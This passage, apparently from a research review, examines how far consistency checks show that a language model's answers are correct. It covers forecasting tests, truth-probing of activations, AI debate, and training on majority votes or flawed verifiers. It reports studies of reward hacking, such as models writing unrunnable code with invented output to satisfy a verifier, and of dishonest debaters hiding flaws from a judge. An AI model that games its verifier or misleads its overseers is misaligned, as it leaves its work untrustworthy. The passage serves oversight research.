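A correct program always passes a valid check, so how much a pass proves depends on how often a wrong program would also pass. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that the multiplication program is correct, a 5% chance that it makes many scattered errors, and a 5% chance that it multiplies by the wrong constant. After enough successful linearity tests, the tester can dismiss the scattered errors, and the chance that the program is correct rises to 90/95, or about 95%. More linearity tests can't raise it further, because a program that multiplies by the wrong constant passes them all. Checking f(1) would show whether the constant is wrong.

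The same reasoning applies to a forecaster. Passing every negation check is good evidence that the forecaster does not overlook the word "not", a mistake GPT-3.5 sometimes made, but it is no evidence against the mistaken beliefs in the ceasefire example. How reassuring the result is therefore depends on which of these mistakes the tester had reason to expect.

Comparing models by how often they pass can also mislead. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept. They then asked each model whether its own output had that property. The models that passed this check more often also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on medical exam questions.

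This result is fragile because it comes from only ten models. It is just significant (p = 0.036) after accounting for the fact that answers from the same model are related. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes involving it. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their twelve tests, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A tendency to say yes could explain part of the result, because a model that approves whatever it reads would pass many of these tests and also overlook a missing safety warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

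Mancoridis and Hitzig's finding is compatible with Potash's puzzles, where larger violations tended to accompany larger errors, because Potash compared answers from the same model, while Mancoridis and Hitzig compared one model with another. A contradiction is still a good reason to distrust the answers involved, but a lower rate of contradictions is, on its own, weak evidence that one model is more trustworthy than another.

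### Looking for truth inside a model

Some researchers have applied consistency rules to a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces internally as it reads a text, instead of to its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern in the activations that tracks whether a statement is true. Finding such a pattern normally requires examples that people have labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues hoped to replace the labels with a rule that truth obeys.

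Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads the activations for each statement and gives it a probability p of being true. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

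The left-hand term enforces the negation rule, and the right-hand term stops the probe from satisfying it by assigning every statement a probability of 50%. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula itself does not favour truth at all. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as having an even number of letters. Let the probe give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. "Are fish mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe gives 1 to "yes". Both terms are then zero:

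[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0

The probe gets this score, the best possible, on every question, whatever the right answer is. Unlike the linearity test, in which every answer constrains the others, the rule connects each statement only to its own negation, so a thousand questions can be answered in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways that all score perfectly.

A further theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. If a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the total is 1.1. Replacing each number with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which total 0.9. Both totals are 0.1 away from 1, so the negation term is unchanged. The same replacement can reverse a probe's answers to any selection of questions. The other term does change in this example, so the theorem uses a corrected version of the formula that treats high and low probabilities alike.

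The formula gives the same score to a probe that detects truth and one that gets everything backwards. In the experiments, researchers determined which they had by comparing the probe's answers with known ones, so the method did need outside information about which answers were correct, though very little.

These theorems show that bad probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A probe can only use patterns that are present in the activations, and it may not be able to express an arbitrary property such as the number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, several on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave probes film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes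 had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her opinion in each case. Nearly half the probes still predicted her view on the topic.

The researchers had planted these distractions, and the probes did well with the ordinary prompts. One model, trained to follow instructions, was misled as clearly as the others only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. So the method can find truth when truth is the most prominent pattern left in the activations. The consistency rule seems to contribute little to this success. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's observation that a standard statistical method, which simply finds the direction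 in which the paired activations differ most, was 97% to 98% as effective in the original experiments.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the assumption behind contrast-consistent search. Before training the probe, the method removes the most obvious difference between the two statements, that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". It then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. This may be false, because a model's representation of what Alice believes can be just as consistent as its representation of the world.

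### Answers that agree in pairs but not together

The ceasefire forecasts pass because they contain no contradiction. Other answers do contradict each other, but pass because the check compares too few of them at once. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are each in one of two rooms, and a model is asked about each pair whether they are in different rooms. It answers yes all three times. The three answers can't all be true, because with only two rooms, at least two of the people must share one. But any two of the answers can be true together, so a tester who compares them two at a time will never find the mistake.

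Checking answers in threes instead of pairs still misses some contradictions. Suppose there are two rooms and 101 people arranged in a circle, and the model says that each person is in a different room from the next. The rooms must then alternate around the circle, but because 101 is odd, the last person ends up in the same room as the first, which contradicts the model's answer about those two. If the tester leaves out any one of the 101 answers, the rest can all be true. The same holds for any larger odd number of people, so no fixed limit on how many answers are checked together is enough to find every contradiction.

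The linearity test has a minimum size for the same reason. *Linearity Testing*, a set of lecture notes by Moshkovitz (2016), covers functions that take a string of zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. The test needs at least three answers from such a function. Suppose a program returns 1 for the strings 01, 10 and 11. Any two of these answers match some linear function, but all three together do not. Since 01 and 10 add up to 11, a linear function that returns 1 for both must return 1 + 1 for 11, which is 0 in this arithmetic.

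A tester can deal with small cases by checking all the answers jointly, as Andrews and Sarkar did with their sets of forecasts.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Long arguments combine both difficulties, because each step can look right when checked, and there may be far too many steps to check together. This matters for debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions people cannot judge directly. Two systems argue for different answers. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for a human judge to settle. The hope was that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

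Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails. They had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller intervals, and almost every interval the judge checks will contain no factor.

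Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could see through this example by learning that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about the physics arguments, because those looked like honest ones. In their general recipe, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon rests on many plausible but false claims, though the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

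Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano give partial trees of honest arguments that had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to favour the honest side. Even that may not be enough, because if an argument depends on 100 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are true.

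They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument if it is either small enough for someone to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong. Robustness makes spot checks much more effective. If a false conclusion requires errors in at least a tenth of the steps, checking 50 random steps will find an error more than 99% of the time. If one error among 10,000 steps is enough to make the conclusion false, the same 50 checks will find it only 0.5% of the time.

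### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side need not find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. Each round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists the smaller claims that would settle the matter.
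2. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims, including how likely they are to be true or false in each combination.
3. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. The prover gains if it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

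For example, if the estimator first gave a claim a 70% probability and its later answers imply 40%, a prover that had said "too high" gains in proportion to the 30-point difference. The debate is therefore a series of consistency checks on the estimator, with the last one made against human judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still give the whole argument a 0% chance, by also predicting that exactly one claim is false. (If it treated the claims as independent, its answers would imply a 35% chance.) The prover must then pick a claim on which the estimator is wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimator's 90% is off by only 10 points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. A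 prover that cannot locate the flaw therefore gains very little.

The proof that honesty is rewarded depends on two assumptions about honest arguments. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim it might have to defend. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε.

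Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter were random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority would certainly be lost, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, because a one-in-a-thousand doubt about each step could amount to certainty that one of them is wrong.

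If both assumptions hold and training reaches the equilibrium that the theory describes, the prover answers almost every question correctly. If an honest argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it even though both systems identify it as correct. The protection against dishonest arguments doesn't require stability. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones, and mathematical proofs are likely to be among the arguments it rejects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

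Three of the paper's authors found an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability and corrected it in a version dated July 2026. The corrected result is still far from a training method. The bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, because the estimator must process every combination of true and false claims. With ten claims, one factor in the bound is about a billion. The proof constructs the estimator using the right answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so a judge may still be misled on a particular one.

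The human judgements that the check relies on can also be wrong. The theorem assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved. If the judges share a misconception about those claims, the prover gets the most reward by agreeing with the misconception.

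## What happens when consistency is enforced or rewarded

Most of the systems described so far were not tuned to pass consistency checks, so their violations showed how they ordinarily answer. Developers have a good reason to tune them, since every contradiction contains at least one mistake. But a system can remove a contradiction without correcting the mistake. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question never breaks the negation rule.

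### Asking for consistency

The mildest method is to change the prompt, which Fluri and colleagues did as a simple stand-in for training. They told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to first write the opposite of each question, then answer both together. The model would then reason about the same pair whether the tester asked about the event or its opposite, so its two answers should agree more often.

| Share of strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-4, negation prompt |
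|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 37.1% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 41.3% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 51.0% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt reduced violations of the rule it targeted, negation. For GPT-4, strong negation violations fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. Rewording violations rose from 13 of 104 questions to 18, and Bayes violations rose from 30 of 51 sets to 35. Those increases are too small to show that the prompt did harm, but neither of the other rules improved in both models. This matters because a developer can train against only a finite list of rules. A short list would be enough if improvement on some rules spread to the rest.

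In a second prompt, the researchers told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that instead. They intended this to reduce rewording violations, but GPT-4's violation rate rose slightly, to 14.4%. Different wordings often led to different standard forms, and the researchers suspect that the instructions also confused the models.

### Contradictions priced as trading profits

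In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) went further and changed the forecasts themselves. They first needed a common unit for violations, because Fluri and colleagues had scored each rule on its own scale. Like Andrews and Sarkar, they treated forecasts as prices and measured a violation by the largest profit a trader can guarantee, but their market pays traders for improving its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ gains log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

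Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The trader moves these prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. Either way the profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. For any forecast p for an event and q for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

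−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by 10 points, but their penalty is about 0.057, nearly six times as large.

Paleka and colleagues then examined whether forecasters that contradict themselves less are also more accurate. They tested 15 forecasters, built on eight language models from 2024, against ten consistency rules. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. They excluded any forecaster that scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

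Accuracy was best predicted by violations of a conditional probability rule, which says that the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both. These violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters with smaller negation violations tended to be slightly less accurate. For all ten rules together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, though an alternative measure of violations gave 0.85 and 0.66.

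These correlations are encouraging but imprecise. At most 14 forecasters were left, and several shared a model, so a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance, and 0.92 is the highest of many. The correlations may also arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

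### Correcting forecasts until they agree

The trader's final prices no longer contradict each other, so they can serve as corrected forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a system that corrects GPT-4o-mini's forecasts this way. Given a question, it writes a related one, gets the model's forecast for each, and returns the trader's price for the original.

One correction doesn't guarantee consistency. If the system answers three successive rewordings of a question with 50%, 60% and 70%, it corrects the first answer to about 55% by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 65% by comparing it with the third, so the two corrected answers still differ by about 10 points. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure up to four times. They tried only a few rules, because four rounds with all ten would have cost about $2,500 per question.

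The table gives the results for news questions after four rounds. "Total probability" is the rule from Potash's textile-plant puzzle.

| Rule used for correction | Failures of that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
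| Total probability | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting the forecasts for negation made them much more consistent on negation but less accurate. It also made them break a rule it had not targeted more often. Under that rule, the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one alone, or lower than their separate probabilities require. The failure rate on this rule rose from 20% to 65%. Violations of the conditional-probability rule, which had tracked accuracy most closely, doubled in size.

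For example, suppose the model gives one event a 30% chance, and gives a 20% chance to that event and another both happening. Asked for the chance that they will *not* both happen, it overlooks the "not" and answers 20% again. The correction gives the two 20% answers equal weight and moves both to 50%. They now obey the negation rule, but the forecast for both events happening is higher than the 30% for the first event. The correction has spread the error from the misread question to one the model had answered sensibly.

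Correcting for rewording or total probability improved accuracy a little, but almost all of the gain came in the first round. After one round of rewording, the Brier score was 0.176 and 22% of rewording checks still failed. Three more rounds cut the failures to 3% but improved the score by only 0.001. The early gain may come from averaging several answers, which reduces random error. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on rules other than the one it used.

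### Rewarding agreement

Training puts more pressure on a check than prompting or correction, because it changes the model itself. In the usual reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program compares each answer with a known correct one. Majority-vote training does without known answers:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, for example 16.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
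3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model attempts more problems, and its new votes set the new labels.

Suppose seven of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, five give the right answer, and four give other answers. The wrong answer wins the vote, so the seven attempts that gave it score above the average reward of 7/16. Training reinforces them and discourages the five right ones. The wrong answer wins by more next time, and eventually all 16 attempts may give it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem in isolation, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

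Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared this reward with true labels on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. When they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on votes, the share of attempts that agreed with the majority rose much faster than with true labels and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Training on votes raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on true labels raised it to 62.7%. The researchers trained and tested on the same problems, so the 62.7% probably includes memorised answers. The gap also depends on the model. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 33.0% with votes and 34.1% with true labels.

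Yang and colleagues slowed the rise in agreement by giving less weight to problems on which the model's attempts produced very few distinct answers, but across five models this added less than one percentage point to average accuracy.

Training can also teach a model to give the same answer regardless of the problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. Its performance improved, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to every problem. In one published example, it had to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Because all its attempts agreed on 0, it earned the full reward.

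The reward depends only on whether the model's attempts at a problem match. Giving the same fixed answer to every problem makes them match every time, which is more reliable than solving the problem, since separate attempts to solve it can go wrong in different ways. Once all 16 attempts are the same, each earns exactly the average reward, so the votes no longer change the model and it has little chance of recovering.

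This is a repeatable error that came directly from the reward. A forecaster with this error would pass a rewording check and even the linearity test, since 0 + 0 = 0. It would fail a negation check, because it gives 0% to both an event and its opposite, and those probabilities should add up to 100%.

### When majority votes help

According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority votes should help because the most common of several answers is right more often than a single attempt. Rewarding the majority answer teaches the model to give it more reliably. But as the model's attempts come to agree, a single attempt gives the same answer as the majority vote, and the vote loses its advantage.

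He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied votes and other rewards that come from the model itself, such as its confidence in its own output. They found that all these rewards sharpen preferences the model already has, so training works only when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness. With every method they tested, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on the initial model than on the training settings. Small datasets were safer, and models trained on them avoided collapse even when all the answers they initially preferred were wrong. That fits the AIME 2024 result, where accuracy on 30 problems levelled off but did not crash.

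Rahman and colleagues also found that only models with earlier extra training in mathematics kept their gains from majority votes. Llama 3.2 3B had failed, but it could learn from votes after the researchers trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. It learned more if they also trained it on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

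The one-problem account can't explain all of the success, because training on votes sometimes teaches a model to solve problems whose majority answer was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way each training step combines the adjustments from a whole batch of problems. They estimate that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined adjustment still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

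Wrong labels cancel out if each one pushes the model in a different direction. In the experiment, flipping 30% of the true rewards at random left the overall direction of the adjustment unchanged. But when the same share was flipped by a common rule, rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the errors added up and destroyed that direction. The damage therefore depends on how much the errors have in common, and a widely shared misconception could do more harm than a larger number of unrelated mistakes.

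Wilson and colleagues measured this on models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly before training had changed them much. Even in their own runs, true labels gave better final results on new problems than votes did. So their account is compatible with a later collapse. If a model starts to favour one answer on every problem, its wrong votes all push the same way and no longer cancel out.

Labels set by a model's own votes also change as the model changes, a weakness that fixed wrong labels don't have. Rahman and colleagues tested fixed wrong labels by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common mistakes. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. A model that answers 0 to everything gets almost no reward from fixed labels, right or wrong, but it gets full reward when its own votes set the labels.

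One remedy is to make agreement harder to achieve, as *Co-rewarding* (2025) does by adding reworded versions of each question. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. The rewordings probably help by penalising answers that depend on a question's exact phrasing. But they can't rule out collapse, because a model that always answers 0 would also give the same answer to every rewording.

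### Keeping some checks out of training

Passing a consistency check is evidence of accuracy only if inaccurate answers are more likely to fail than accurate ones. Suppose half of a forecaster's answers are badly wrong, and a check flags 60% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, which have small inconsistencies. An answer that passes then has a 69% chance of being good. If training cuts both failure rates to 5% without correcting the forecasts, an answer that passes has a 50% chance of being good, the same as without the check. Paleka and colleagues warn that training could exploit consistency in this way. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

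Testing with other rules can restore some of the lost value, but only if the shortcut breaks those rules. When Paleka and colleagues corrected forecasts for negation, the average violation fell for four of the nine other rules and rose for five, while accuracy got worse. A tester who had used only those four rules would have thought the forecaster had improved.

The 50% forecaster helps show which rules to keep back. It obeys seven of the ten rules, including all four that improved. It breaks the three that require forecasts for different events to multiply or add up correctly, such as the conditional-probability rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On the news questions, those three also tracked accuracy best. A rule seems more informative when a forecaster can't satisfy it by giving every question the same answer.

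Developers can also spoil a reserved check without training on it. If they run it on 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest violations, they have optimised against it by selection. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing rules at random for each question during training, or having a second system look for checks that the model will fail. Either would reduce the reward for a narrow shortcut. But the ceasefire forecaster's mistaken probabilities are perfectly consistent with each other, so they would satisfy any rule of probability the tester had kept back, and training on those rules would not penalise its forecasts.

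## How a flawed reward turns into a repeated error

Most training for mathematics and programming relies on an outside check rather than on labels the model sets by majority vote over its own answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and that decision is the reward. The verifier may be a program that compares a number with an answer key, a set of tests for the model's code, or another language model.

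Verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers (false positives) and sometimes reject right ones (false negatives). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives examples of each. Common software for checking mathematics accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer, depending on its settings. Some language models used as judges approved a response that consisted only of a colon.

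*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors, which a model can't learn to cause, from systematic ones, which it can. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on the question or the answer, for example on whether the answer contains a certain word.

### Random errors and the reward gap

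With random errors, a right answer earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate (FNR). A wrong answer earns 1 only when the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is the false-positive rate (FPR). The gap between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

and the model's average reward is

reward = FPR + J × accuracy

As long as J is positive, the model can raise its reward only by becoming more accurate. Noise reduces the reward for each improvement, but it doesn't change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

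*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that during training, right answers take over if J is positive, wrong answers take over if it is negative, and there is no systematic change if it is zero. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python matched the predicted boundary at zero.

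The equations also predict that training spreads wrong answers more evenly. Every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted at random, but the model produces common wrong answers more often, so training penalises them more often. Random noise with a positive J should therefore make errors less repeatable.

In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, so a delay can lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad's model finished with a score of 20.8 without noise. At J = 0.3, it finished with 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

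Smaller amounts of noise do less harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed all the rewards for a problem with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. At 20% (J = 0.6), an 8-billion-parameter model finished within 1 percentage point of its usual score on short programming problems, though the data are also compatible with a loss of almost 3 points. They add that their noise does not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots.

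### A phrase the verifier always accepts

Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers at random and never rejects a right one. The model's average reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Solving 70% of the problems would raise it to 0.76. But if the verifier also accepts every answer that contains a particular phrase, a model that always uses the phrase gets a reward of 1.0 on every problem, including those it can't solve.

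At first, the phrase might appear in only one answer in 1,000. Answers with the phrase earn a reward of 1.0, and the others average 0.68. If each round of training changes how common an answer is in proportion to its reward, the ratio of answers with the phrase to answers without it grows by a factor of 1.47 per round. The phrase would then appear in half of all answers after 18 rounds and in 99% after 30. A wrong answer that the verifier accepted once by luck averages only 0.2 over repeated attempts, so it becomes less common.

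This calculation assumes that accuracy stays at 60%, but accuracy normally rises during training. A model that solved every problem would gain nothing from the phrase, so the hack raises the reward most on problems that are too hard for the model. Training cannot reinforce a phrase that the model never produces. Once the phrase appears in every answer, learning stops, as it does in majority-vote training when all the attempts agree.

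### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an exact verifier and trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the percentage of new sums each model solved on a single attempt.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
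| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo3-7B had not fully caught up by the end. Systematic false negatives also did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. When the verifier rejected every English answer, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning arithmetic.

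Systematic false positives did far more damage. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct working and then stopped improving. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and invented its output. One answer to the sum above was about −33.05, but the correct answer is 79.637. Every such answer earned full reward, so the models lost the arithmetic they had known before training.

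To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a phrase were right more or less often than the model's other attempts. They then used 51 phrases as triggers, one per training run. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and tended to accompany wrong ones. Rewarding it left the model repeating its instructions, with accuracy near 2%. "Let me verify" also tended to accompany wrong answers but was less common, at 5.9%. This phrase faded during training, and accuracy reached 89%. "Add the first" was about as rare but tended to accompany right answers. It spread, and accuracy levelled off at 72%.

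So a rare phrase doesn't always take over the way it does in the simple calculation. Training may increase accuracy first and remove the phrase along with the wrong answers that contained it. It also matters how reliably the verifier accepts the phrase. The models didn't exploit "python" when the verifier accepted it only half the time.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted these results poorly. Egashira and colleagues also narrowed the rule that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This reduced initial false positives but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that a one-sided rule teaches the model to err in the same direction every time.

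That would be a repeatable tendency in the answers themselves. The keywords produced a weaker effect, a repeated habit similar to a confident tone. The invented outputs in the "python" runs were arbitrary, so asking the same question again would probably expose many of them.

A model can also develop a habit without a magic word. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could calculate exactly which features of the request had determined the decision. One of their flawed verifiers checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the explanations scored 0.940 on this verifier, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation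 from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This verifier did so 21% of the time. Together, this error rate, a verifier's tendency to score too high or too low, and how quickly its reward reached the maximum predicted the kind of failure, but did not reliably predict its severity. The padding verifier did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount of harm varied widely.

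### Test suites that leak

A flawed reward produces a repeatable error, in the strict sense, only if the verifier keeps accepting the same wrong answer. Tests for code often do this even when nobody has planted a mistake. If a set of tests doesn't include an empty list, it will always accept a program that fails only on empty lists.

Zhang (2026) measured the effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main statistical tests and thresholds before collecting data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a newer set (about 105 per problem), and did five runs of 400 steps with each set.

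With the original tests, the model earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new problems it did only 0.20 points worse, and the data ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. Of the programs that earned reward in the first quarter of training, 14.5% failed the newer tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference that could be due to chance.

The leaks could be predicted before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. On the problems this flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Only about half of the rewarded programs that failed were actually faulty, because the newer tests also had defects.

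The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang looked at 11 cases in which a characteristic wrong output kept earning reward. In nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' wrong programs that passed the original tests as among the trained models'. In the largest case, the 55 faulty programs were all different, so training had not led to one repeated program, although differently written programs can share a bug.

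The reward only partly explains the repeated error. A faulty program and a correct one earn the same reward if both pass, so the reward doesn't favour the faulty one. When every passing program is faulty, training pushes only towards faulty programs. This happened in about 12% of the groups in which anything passed.

A fixed flaw in a verifier is therefore not enough to make its errors dominate. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, and new 800-step runs with them also showed no growth. For one of them, though, the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points. Larger models or much longer training might still give different results.

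### Inherited or amplified

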